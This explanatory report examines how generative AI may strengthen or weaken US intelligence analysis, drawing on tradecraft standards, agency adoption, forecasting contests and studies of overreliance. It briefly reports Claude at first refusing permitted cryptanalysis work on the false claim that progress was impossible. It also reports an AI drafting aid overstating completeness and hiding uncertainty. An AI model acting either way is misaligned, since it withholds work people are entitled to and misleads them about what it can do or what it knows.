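# Will AI improve or erode the craft of intelligence analysis? What intelligence scholars argue

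## What analytic tradecraft is and how agencies now use AI

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning incomplete and often deceptive information into judgments that policymakers can use. Analytic tradecraft is practitioners' term for the methods and standards they use to reach, check and explain those judgments. In the United States, analysis is the job of the Intelligence Community, a group of government agencies that includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for all of them.

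Governments need analysts because policymakers cannot directly observe things like another country's foreign policy deliberations or an enemy's missiles. They therefore delegate gathering and interpreting information to an intelligence service, according to *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's own journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin. Case officers, satellites and intercepts supply the information, and analysts do most of the interpreting.

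Generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content, is now used for that second task. In this field the term mostly refers to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can summarize, draft, translate and answer questions. Scholars and former intelligence officers disagree about whether generative AI will make analysis better or worse. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what analysts do and what rules they work under.

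### From raw reports to a key judgment

An all-source analyst draws on every kind of collection. The analyst usually covers a narrow subject, such as one country's missile forces, and receives a steady flow of new material: reports from human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images and foreign newspapers. Much of it is irrelevant, some of it is wrong, and an adversary may have planted some of it. The analyst sorts this material, asks how each source could know the information and why the source would share it, tests possible explanations, and writes a paper. Colleagues, editors and analysts at other agencies then critique the draft. Busy readers turn first to the key judgments, the main conclusions, where the analyst states how likely something is and how confident they are in that assessment.

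Gerald McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, wrote *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper uses a hypothetical case to show how easily an analyst can present a conclusion as fact. A surveillance team follows an espionage suspect and reports that the suspect ran red lights, drove against the traffic on a one-way street and then pulled over. A hurried summary would say the suspect drove "evasively", which is already a conclusion. A careful analyst reports the observations unchanged, then states the assumption that people who drive like this are often checking whether anyone is following them, and cites support for it.

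The judgment comes only after the facts and the assumption, and might be that the suspect is likely using counter-surveillance techniques. A separate sentence would add that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one outing. The analyst's paper also has to address the possibility that the driver was lost or drunk, since either would leave much the same trail. McMahon then imagines a second report, which establishes that someone else was driving. An analyst who has kept facts, assumption and judgment separate can revise the case in a minute, while one who has only the word "evasively" in the file may not notice that anything needs revising.

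### The Iraq estimate and ICD 203

The written standards came out of a much larger failure. In October 2002 the Intelligence Community issued a National Intelligence Estimate, its most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programs. Its key judgments were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. Analysts had treated long-held assumptions about Saddam Hussein's regime as findings, and on biological weapons they had relied heavily on a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

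McMahon traces the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 back to that estimate. The act created ODNI and required it to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft. ODNI put this mandate into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

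Its first four standards repeat the statute: objectivity, political independence, timeliness and use of all available sources. Under the fifth, every analytic product must meet nine tradecraft standards. In plain words, analysts must:

1. Describe how good and how credible their sources, data and methods are, including the chance that someone is deceiving them.
2. State how uncertain each major judgment is, and explain why.
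3. Keep reported information apart from their own assumptions and judgments.
4. Weigh plausible alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what the customer needs to know and what follows from it.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front and contrary information in view.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier products, and what changed it.
8. Make the most accurate judgments they can, without ducking hard ones for fear of being wrong.
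9. Use maps, charts and other visuals where these convey something better than prose.

The surveillance example depends on the third standard, whose terms ODNI defines. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument," and judgments are conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an assumption is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, the analyst should state it explicitly and explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were false.

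Some practitioners think the tradecraft standards put too little emphasis on relevance to the decision-maker. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* complains that it comes fifth of the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. The article cites Sherman Kent, who defined intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action. Kent ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, and many analysts treat him as the founder of their profession.

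For the second standard ODNI supplies a scale. Analysts who express a likelihood must take their words from one of two columns:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
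| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Long before the table existed, Kent had encountered the problem it addresses. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled an estimate that described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility." He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

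An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on the number and quality of sources, the strength of the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the topic. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse confidence with likelihood, analysts are not allowed to state a level of both in the same sentence.

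It is unclear how closely analysts follow the scale in practice. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the framework, and that analysts mostly write "likely" and "unlikely." The same writer objects that the scale makes analysts distinguish probabilities too finely, in steps of five percentage points. That seems overstated, since the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide. Both terms are on the scale, but readers of a finished assessment can't tell whether an analyst who wrote "likely" meant 55 to 80 percent or just "I think so."

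Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that analysts use to expose their assumptions and biases. In one, analysts score rival hypotheses against each piece of evidence. The techniques grew out of Kent's campaign to make analysis as rigorous as a scholarly discipline and, more directly, out of the work of Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. Heuer used cognitive psychology to explain why able analysts cling to first impressions, and he devised the hypothesis-scoring method.

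ODNI checks whether analysts' work meets the standards. According to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*, it evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the community, confidentially surveys thousands of analysts and managers every year, interviews hundreds of senior customers and reports the results to Congress. Each agency must also run its own reviews, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

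ICD 203 has hardly changed in a decade. A technical amendment in late 2022 dealt with the ombuds, and another made annual training in the standards compulsory. As of August 2026, *IC Analytic Standards* listed the latest approval as June 2023. There is no public sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' online list of directives shows 2025 amendments to some neighboring directives but none to ICD 203, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the 2022 amendment. The directive does not mention AI, and McMahon and others want ODNI to fix that omission.

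### What the agencies have disclosed about AI

In the spring of 2024, the CIA's only large-scale use of an LLM on the public record was Osiris, a tool it had built for the whole Intelligence Community to search and summarize open sources, according to an interview with Nand Mulchandani carried by Fortune (2024). Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, compared a generative system that makes things up to a "drunk friend at a bar", useful for jolting someone out of conventional thinking but not for designing an airplane.

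Two years later, the agency spoke about AI quite differently. On April 9, 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that works on technology and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* has the fullest news account. The projects included data processing and language translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarizes Politico's coverage. The CIA has not published a breakdown of the projects, so the total doesn't show how widely the agency uses AI. A project can be a trial that a few people run for a month or a system that thousands use daily.

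The CIA's first AI-generated report drew headlines, but accounts of it conflict. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human was involved, and The Decoder also calls it fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the event, calls it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a term that could cover almost any level of human involvement. An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), places the report in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If that is right, the AI wrote up collected information for all-source analysts to use and did not do all-source analysis itself. The blog is a weak source, though, since it describes a doubling of the CIA's technology reporting as a "200% increase". Nobody outside the agency can currently say what the report was about, who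 read it or whether it was any good, so it is poor evidence for either side of the argument.

Ellis's plans affect analysts more directly. Semafor reported that the CIA wants AI "coworkers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. They would triage incoming material and flag trends for a human to review. They would also help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. But in a key judgment, an analyst commits to what is happening, how likely it is and how firm the grounds are. If an AI drafts that judgment, it has at least proposed answers to all three, and the analyst starts from those answers instead of from the reports.

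Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He also expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" by then. SCSP says the purpose is to free officers from routine sifting so they have more time for critical thinking, mentorship and high-stakes judgment. At the same summit, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, favored letting analysts experiment widely while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers.

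The DIA also has an AI tool, called ChatDIA, and military intelligence staff in the Pacific pair technical experts with commands to put such tools into service in as little as three months, according to SCSP. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was writing a policy framework and standards for AI adoption, as part of a modernization effort centered on cybersecurity and information technology. Standards of that kind govern networks and software, not how an analyst should cite a paragraph that a model drafted.

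On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. That requirement stems from a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In April, Ellis had said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and would spread its business across several vendors. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President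 Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

In a speech on June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and of taking "smart risks" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). Buying new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year. It has also reorganized its digital directorate around cybersecurity, data and infrastructure, and begun standardizing its data so that officers can search more of it.

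In October, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The official responsible for the analytic standards now also leads White House AI policy. By early December, neither ODNI nor the CIA had publicly announced any further step on AI in analysis.

Ratcliffe, like Ellis, distinguished the machine's work from the officer's, saying that good intelligence needs good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow." Hardly anyone in the debate rejects that principle. But analysts use and develop judgment throughout the process. They learn which sources to distrust by reading many reports, most of them dull, and they often find the flaw in an argument while trying to write it down. Reading and drafting are also the tasks that an LLM does fastest, so the dispute is over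 which parts of the work a machine can take over without weakening the rest.

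## The case that AI will improve analysis

Amy Zegart and Michael Morell made the best-known argument for bringing AI into intelligence analysis in 2019, before ChatGPT, in the Foreign Affairs article "Spies, Lies, and Algorithms." Zegart is a Stanford political scientist who studies why intelligence agencies fail, and Morell is a former deputy director and acting director of the CIA. They warned that US intelligence agencies had to adapt to new technology or fail. They thought the agencies had successfully remade themselves after the September 11 attacks but would have to do so again, because AI, biotechnology and quantum computing were giving adversaries new capabilities.

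Morell's part of the argument dates from that essay. Zegart has since developed the argument in a Stanford policy brief (March 2021), a book with the same title as the essay (2022), a book chapter (2023) and interviews, including one from November 2023. She formed most of these views before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the AI she had in mind mostly recognized objects in images and patterns in data.

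### Zegart's argument

The argument starts with the volume of data, which doubles worldwide every 24 months by an estimate Zegart often cites. In *I Spy a Problem*, Zegart (2023) describes a soldier in the Middle East who, by his own count, received 10,000 classified intelligence emails in 120 days. That is about 83 a day, more than anyone could read carefully, and it excludes unclassified material.

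Much of the new data is also open to anyone, which makes secrets less valuable. In 2020 Iran said that a small fire had broken out in an industrial shed. Within hours, two researchers using only their computers and the internet identified the building as a centrifuge plant at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. A year later, researchers in California found more than 200 new missile silos in China on commercial satellite images. Zegart writes in the 2022 book, in an extract carried by Vulners, that secrets once gave a huge advantage and that open information increasingly does now. Intelligence reports traditionally began with clandestine material and added open sources. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from 2021, she proposes starting with open sources and then adding clandestine material, with AI sifting the information.

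Rivals have the same data and tools, and Zegart (2021) argues in *The Moment of Reckoning* that they can exploit them without American limits on privacy and civil liberties. Leaders also have less time to decide. President Kennedy had 13 days to deliberate over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Bush had under 13 hours on September 11 to review who was responsible and announce a response. Zegart thinks the next president may have 13 minutes. She concedes that speed is also dangerous. In 2016, Pakistan's defense minister responded to a fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat with a reminder of Pakistan's own arsenal.

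Zegart has researched the last step most. She argues that agencies fail to adapt mainly because of their structure, culture and career incentives, and only secondarily because they lack money. Intelligence budgets fell by about a fifth in the 1990s, when the agencies warned of the growing terrorist danger but stayed organized for the Cold War. Budgets grew by 49 percent in real terms between 2001 and 2022, yet she finds the agencies struggling again. She wrote in Nextgov's *In the Deepfake Era, Counterterrorism Is Harder* (2019) that many insiders had seen the terrorist threat coming and pressed for reforms but could not get them enacted.

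She counts 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have penetrated the September 11 plot. In early 2000 the CIA knew the full names of two of the future hijackers and knew that one held a US visa. Between 50 and 60 of its officials had access to this information. For a year and a half nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI, because the CIA was not in the habit of watchlisting terrorists. When the FBI heard, 19 days before the attack, it treated the search as routine and gave it to a single field office, under an agent just out of his rookie year. The two men had been living in San Diego under their real names and were listed in the telephone directory.

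This history is good evidence that agencies adapt slowly. It is much weaker evidence that AI would help, since people can find a name in a phone book without an algorithm. Zegart recognizes this, and her main remedy is a new agency for open sources, which could hire engineers without long waits for clearances and test tools before the secret agencies adopt them. The 2019 warning had not produced quick results. A reviewer of the 2022 book for Law & Liberty thought it telling that she still had to argue the case more than two years later.

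### Counting the trucks

Zegart wants AI to augment analysts. She told Stanford HAI that satellites and algorithms can count the trucks on a bridge but can't determine what their presence means. If analysts spend less time counting, they have more time to work out what the trucks are doing there and why.

The evidence that AI can help with counting is solid. A Stanford study that Zegart cites used a machine learning algorithm to count trucks crossing from China to North Korea in hundreds of satellite images. The algorithm was 225 times faster than an experienced imagery analyst and just as accurate. An algorithm can also narrow down where in China an analyst has to look for surface-to-air missiles.

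For the interpreting half, she relies mostly on the nature of the questions. A UK government guide, *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, similarly distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. More information can solve a puzzle, such as where an adversary keeps its missiles. A mystery, such as what the adversary's leader will do with them, grows out of human behavior and may have no answer that an analyst can know.

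By November 2023 Zegart was also worried about overuse. In Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart* (2023) she joked that intelligence has two AI problems, "not enough AI" and "too much AI." She warned that analysts who rely on AI may give too much weight to what can be counted and neglect an army's morale, a regime's corruption or a leader's mood. She added that AI helps when the future resembles the past but is less good at spotting discontinuous change, which analysts are often there to catch.

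### How AI forecasts compare with experts' forecasts

Forecasting tournaments test where the line between counting and interpreting lies. Counting can't settle whether a government will fall or sign a treaty, so a forecaster has to weigh motives and circumstances and commit to a probability, much as an analyst does in a key judgment.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run such a test since 2024. Ten professional forecasters and a large field of AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, does the same for the professionals, and scores the teams against each other. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record:

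| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025 the professionals won easily. A year later their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result, −4.87 to 2.37, excludes a gap as large as the one in 2025, though it doesn't prove the teams are equal. The best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

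A result from the spring supports Zegart. Metaculus reported that the bots came out ahead on numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But the comparison included only 21 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so it is weak evidence.

*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his 2025 view that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but the tournament scores also support his change of view.

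The second main test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses Brier scores, which square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to an event that occurs scores 0.09, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. It announced likely parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

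That claim is less certain than the Metaculus result. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute covers the period since then with a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main complaint, which is fair even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work. Good Judgment's earlier objection no longer holds. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed to the superforecasters' large lead on questions taken from prediction markets, which often depend on one-off events. By July, an AI system ranked above them on those questions too.

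Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a problem that matters more for intelligence. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August clearly beat that price. A system can therefore score very well by staying close to the market price, but an analyst assessing a secret missile program has no such price to copy.

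Tournaments differ from an analyst's job in other ways. Someone else chooses the questions, and the answers arrive within months. None of these contests tests how a forecaster would handle a fabricator like Curveball. Policymakers also tend to ask conditional questions, such as how a rival would respond to sanctions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters on such questions. He also describes a discontinuous change that leading human and AI forecasters both missed. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year at 5 percent. Zegart's warning about futures that don't resemble the past seems right, but it applies to human forecasters as well.

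The results undercut the strict version of Zegart's division of labor, in which machines count and only people can interpret. Some writers on intelligence, including Zachery Tyson Brown, still doubt machine judgment. But an analyst who calls a foreign election result "likely" without looking at an AI forecast is now ignoring a second opinion about as accurate as an expert team's. Zegart's task force proposed a use for such opinions in 2021. Teams called "red cells" would use AI and open sources to compete with analysts who had access to secrets, and so expose those analysts' assumptions.

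### Replacing the intelligence cycle

Zegart would have AI help with the existing work, but three CIA strategists, one now retired, want to reorganize it. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose replacing the intelligence cycle, the traditional sequence in which agencies collect information, process it, analyze it and send the result to policymakers. Teams of officers and AI systems would do all these steps at once, drawing on a shared pool of data.

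They expect three phases. First, AI takes over repetitive tasks while officers check its output. It then becomes a collaborator that combines sources while officers guide the hypotheses. In the last phase, it acts as a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, develops strategies, and finds and exploits openings to influence adversaries on its own. Officers keep oversight and make the final decisions, although the teams could act within their missions without asking superiors each time.

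The article, in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, proposes a program but offers no trial or worked example, and it says the program depends on substantial advances in AI. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps," which should worry an analyst. This may only mean something ordinary, such as estimating a missing trade figure. But tradecraft requires analysts to keep reported information separate from assumptions, and the article doesn't explain how a reader would tell a synthesized data point from a collected one.

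Charles Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, argues against using analysis to shape what adversaries do. Under ODNI's guidance, intelligence should inform decisions, not recommend policy, and ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape their work for advocacy. Russo supports using AI to test assumptions, clarify uncertainty and improve sourcing, but he fears that it will become the excuse for turning analysis into a tool of intervention.

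The CIA has always run covert operations as well as writing assessments, so influence is not new to it. The problem arises when the same team does both, because it then judges whether its own operation is working. In 1961 the officers who planned the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba also assessed its chances, while the agency's analysts were largely shut out, and the landing collapsed within three days. Russo's objection does not rule out the rest of the proposal, because an agency could run collection and analysis side by side and still separate the people who assess an adversary from those trying to influence it.

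### Keeping what the finished paper leaves out

In July 2026, a group of commercial intelligence practitioners made a more practical proposal in The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*. They also want to drop the cycle, but they mainly object to the finished paper. An analyst considers several hypotheses, decides how far to trust each source and notes what might change the assessment. Most of that reasoning is lost when the analyst compresses it into a few pages.

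They argue that with AI handling the volume, analysts could record each of these steps as structured data. In McMahon's surveillance case, the record would include the hypothesis that the driver was drunk, the analyst's reason for rejecting it and the weight given to the team's report. When the second report showed that someone else had been driving, the analyst could find every judgment that depended on the first report. Customers could query the current state of the analysis instead of waiting for the next paper.

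The record would also let agencies score analysts. The system stores each judgment unedited and compares it with what happened. If the judgment was wrong, a reviewer can look for the source or assumption responsible. The practitioners say that scoring makes errors measurable but does not in itself make anyone more accurate. They hope that improvement will follow.

They oversell the novelty when they say that accuracy becomes measurable "for the first time in history." More than a decade ago, the Intelligence Community's own research agency funded the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Scoring the reasoning behind everyday assessments, along with the final probability, would be new. The group admits that it does not yet have a long track record.

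These enthusiasts still refuse to let AI make the judgments. They say a model can produce fluent reasoning, but nobody can rely on its account as a true record of why it reached a conclusion. That is a good reason for caution, though it applies to people too. Heuer, who devised the hypothesis-scoring method, warned that experienced analysts have a poor grasp of which information drives their judgments. A log would preserve only what analysts believed about their reasoning at the time, but that is still far more than a finished paper preserves. It would also create a new danger for a secret agency, because a foreign spy would want to steal a searchable file of every source and doubt.

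### An argument from 1960

CIA officers have had much of this discussion before. In *The Computer*, published in Studies in Intelligence in 1960, Joseph Becker expected machines to help with filing, translation and abstracts, and to match incoming reports against a list of words that interested each analyst. He warned that computers were not "glamorous Aladdin's lamps" but extensions of human skill. He thought reorganizing the agencies around them would take five to seven years and perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

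For *We Have Been Here Before* (2026), Kenneth Malphurs of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service had an AI model rewrite that article, replacing "computer" with "AI" and changing as little else as possible. He found that the passages about the institution held up best. Becker's advice on training, staffing and employees' fear of the machine "taking over" still reads plausibly, as does the Aladdin's lamp warning. The matching of reports to analysts sounds like a modern recommendation system.

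The passages about hardware became absurd with "AI" in them, but two other failures are more interesting. Becker wrote that the machine does not "think" but runs through predetermined operations. That was a plain description in 1960, but with "AI" in it the sentence makes a disputed claim. He also wrote that smooth machine translation might be many years away, which now reads as too pessimistic. Malphurs concludes that the institution's problems recur even though the technology is different. One difference is that analysts can now try AI without a programmer, so agencies often have to govern a tool that is already in use.

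Malphurs also used AI to help write his article, and found it quick and useful for summarizing Becker, comparing the texts and producing a usable draft. It was worse at deciding what mattered and what to leave out. It generalized where he wanted specifics, made everything sound "slightly more complete than it really was," and tended to sound authoritative rather than admit uncertainty. This is one writer's experience with one essay, but failing to admit uncertainty is a serious fault in a profession whose standards require analysts to state how unsure they are.

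Becker also wrote that because machines follow rules consistently, they guarantee "unprecedented uniformity of product," a benefit Malphurs does not discuss. Uniformity is clearly a virtue in an index of documents, but in the judgments of several thousand analysts it is one of the things critics of AI fear most.

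## The case that AI will erode skill and make judgments alike

Few critics deny that AI saves analysts time. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer, wrote in Studies in Intelligence in March 2024 that AI would soon draft analysts' emails and outdo the best open-source analysts at working out where an image comes from. He objected to building generative AI into the agencies' most sensitive work before anyone could tell in advance where it would fail. His case has four premises:

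1. The questions that matter most are about intent. They concern what a few foreign leaders want and will do, and individuals are much harder to predict than groups.
2. The evidence on such questions is sparse and contradictory, and more data will never fill every gap.
3. Adversaries plant lies. Brown compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle.
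4. Analysts bridge the gaps with tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. It comes from long immersion in a country's language, history and culture.

Brown concludes that generative AI suits the routine parts of the job. Like Zegart, he thinks AI works well on regular patterns but poorly on the exceptions that cause intelligence failures.

Better models don't weaken the premises about sparse evidence and deception, because those premises describe the world rather than AI. Easily made AI fakes probably strengthen the premise about deception, as Brown expected. The premise about intent also still holds, but his inference that AI is ill suited to questions about intent has held up poorly, as the forecasting tournaments show.

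Experts can't state the rules behind their tacit knowledge, so nobody can program those rules into a computer. A language model can learn from examples instead, but much of what a veteran analyst has learned from colleagues and sources was never written down for a model to learn from.

Brown's other complaints were about the models available when he wrote. He cited chatbots that invented legal precedents, training text that was mostly from the English-speaking world, and conclusions that were "rudimentary." An agency can measure all of these problems in the model it is about to buy, and examples from 2023 are weak evidence about a model from late 2026.

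### Influence before the conclusion

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at National Intelligence University, argued in the same journal in June 2026 that generative AI takes part in analysts' reasoning early on, by shaping how they frame a problem and which options they consider. Earlier technology gave analysts more data and faster processing, but people still did the reasoning.

Suppose an analyst asks a model why a neighboring army has moved fuel trucks to the border. The model suggests an exercise, a bluff or preparation for an attack. The analyst can weigh all three with perfect tradecraft and never consider that the army moved the trucks because their depot flooded. A reviewer will see three hypotheses and sound reasoning about each. An analyst who reads only the model's final answer can disagree with it, but a missing hypothesis is much harder to notice.

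Pfaff also expects AI co-authorship to hurt junior analysts by reducing the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them to think analytically. When a senior colleague asks "how would this source know that?", the junior analyst learns something only if they chose to rely on the source themselves. If a model made the choice, they may have no reasoning to defend. This is plausible, but she offers no measurements of mentoring before and after AI.

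One of her premises is wrong. She writes that AI cannot think, and that an LLM, if asked, will explain that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. The following month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate US standard. The attack exploits a mathematical symmetry that nobody had used before, and cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. That is new knowledge, whether or not finding it counts as thinking. The model needed 60 hours and occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

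The same work shows why asking a model about its limits is a bad way to test them. When researchers asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, it at first refused to try, on the grounds that progress was impossible. After some prodding, it found an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best.

Pfaff's main argument doesn't depend on the premise. A model that produces original and persuasive hypotheses will have more influence on how analysts frame problems than one that repeats the obvious. But that influence could now improve their framing, because such a model might suggest the flooded depot.

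The remaining difficulty is checking the model's work. The researchers could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it. The AES attack was impractical to run, and two people spent nearly a month becoming confident in an idea that had taken the model a week. An analyst usually can't run any such test on a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions.

Pfaff recommends that agencies mark AI contributions, describe the prompts behind them, and enforce dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analytic techniques. She also wants them to combine several AI models with human judgment, train analysts in AI's limits, and keep audit logs so that reviewers can trace mistakes to AI-derived judgments. The evidence below bears mostly on analyst training and the use of several models.

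### What studies of other professions found

Critics often conflate two kinds of harm. Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong answer. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because the machine does the work, and the lack of skill becomes apparent only once the machine is gone.

Brown's main evidence was a recruiting experiment from 2022, before ChatGPT, which Dell’Acqua describes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 job applications. They had to pick out candidates with strong math skills, which he could check against test scores. Some worked alone, and others got recommendations from an algorithm whose accuracy they knew. These are the results for the 32 applications that counted, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics:

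| Algorithm's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent one, and were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI makes people "fall asleep at the wheel." But the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. It reaches borderline significance only on a second measure, which also counts how confident recruiters were.

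Popular accounts have made the result sound worse than it was. In the table, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick, in an excerpt published by Big Think, writes that the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions.

The table also suggests that recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, a problem the title doesn't mention. They would have scored 85 percent if they had copied the algorithm every time. Instead, they overruled it about a quarter of the time and scored 74 percent, so most of their overrides must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

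The same pattern appeared in a randomized trial of physicians diagnosing written cases, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent.

People also rely too much on AI, and the best evidence comes from cases where the AI is wrong. Mollick describes an experiment with a task that combined a statistical trap with misleading data, which makes it closer to intelligence work than reading résumés is. Consultants got it right 84 percent of the time on their own and only 60 to 70 percent with AI. When Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people research decisions with an LLM-based search tool, participants finished faster but relied too much on the model when it erred. Color-coded highlighting helped them catch the errors. The *International AI Safety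 Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one if they already liked AI or if correcting it took extra effort, as it does every day for analysts on a deadline.

There is much less evidence for deskilling itself. The most cited study, by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology (2025), followed 19 endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI that flags growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at 1,443 procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of those done before the clinics adopted AI and 22.4 percent of those done afterward, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop of six points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. But the study had no control group, so other changes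 at the clinics might explain part of the drop, and Sánchez classes the finding as a signal, not a demonstrated effect.

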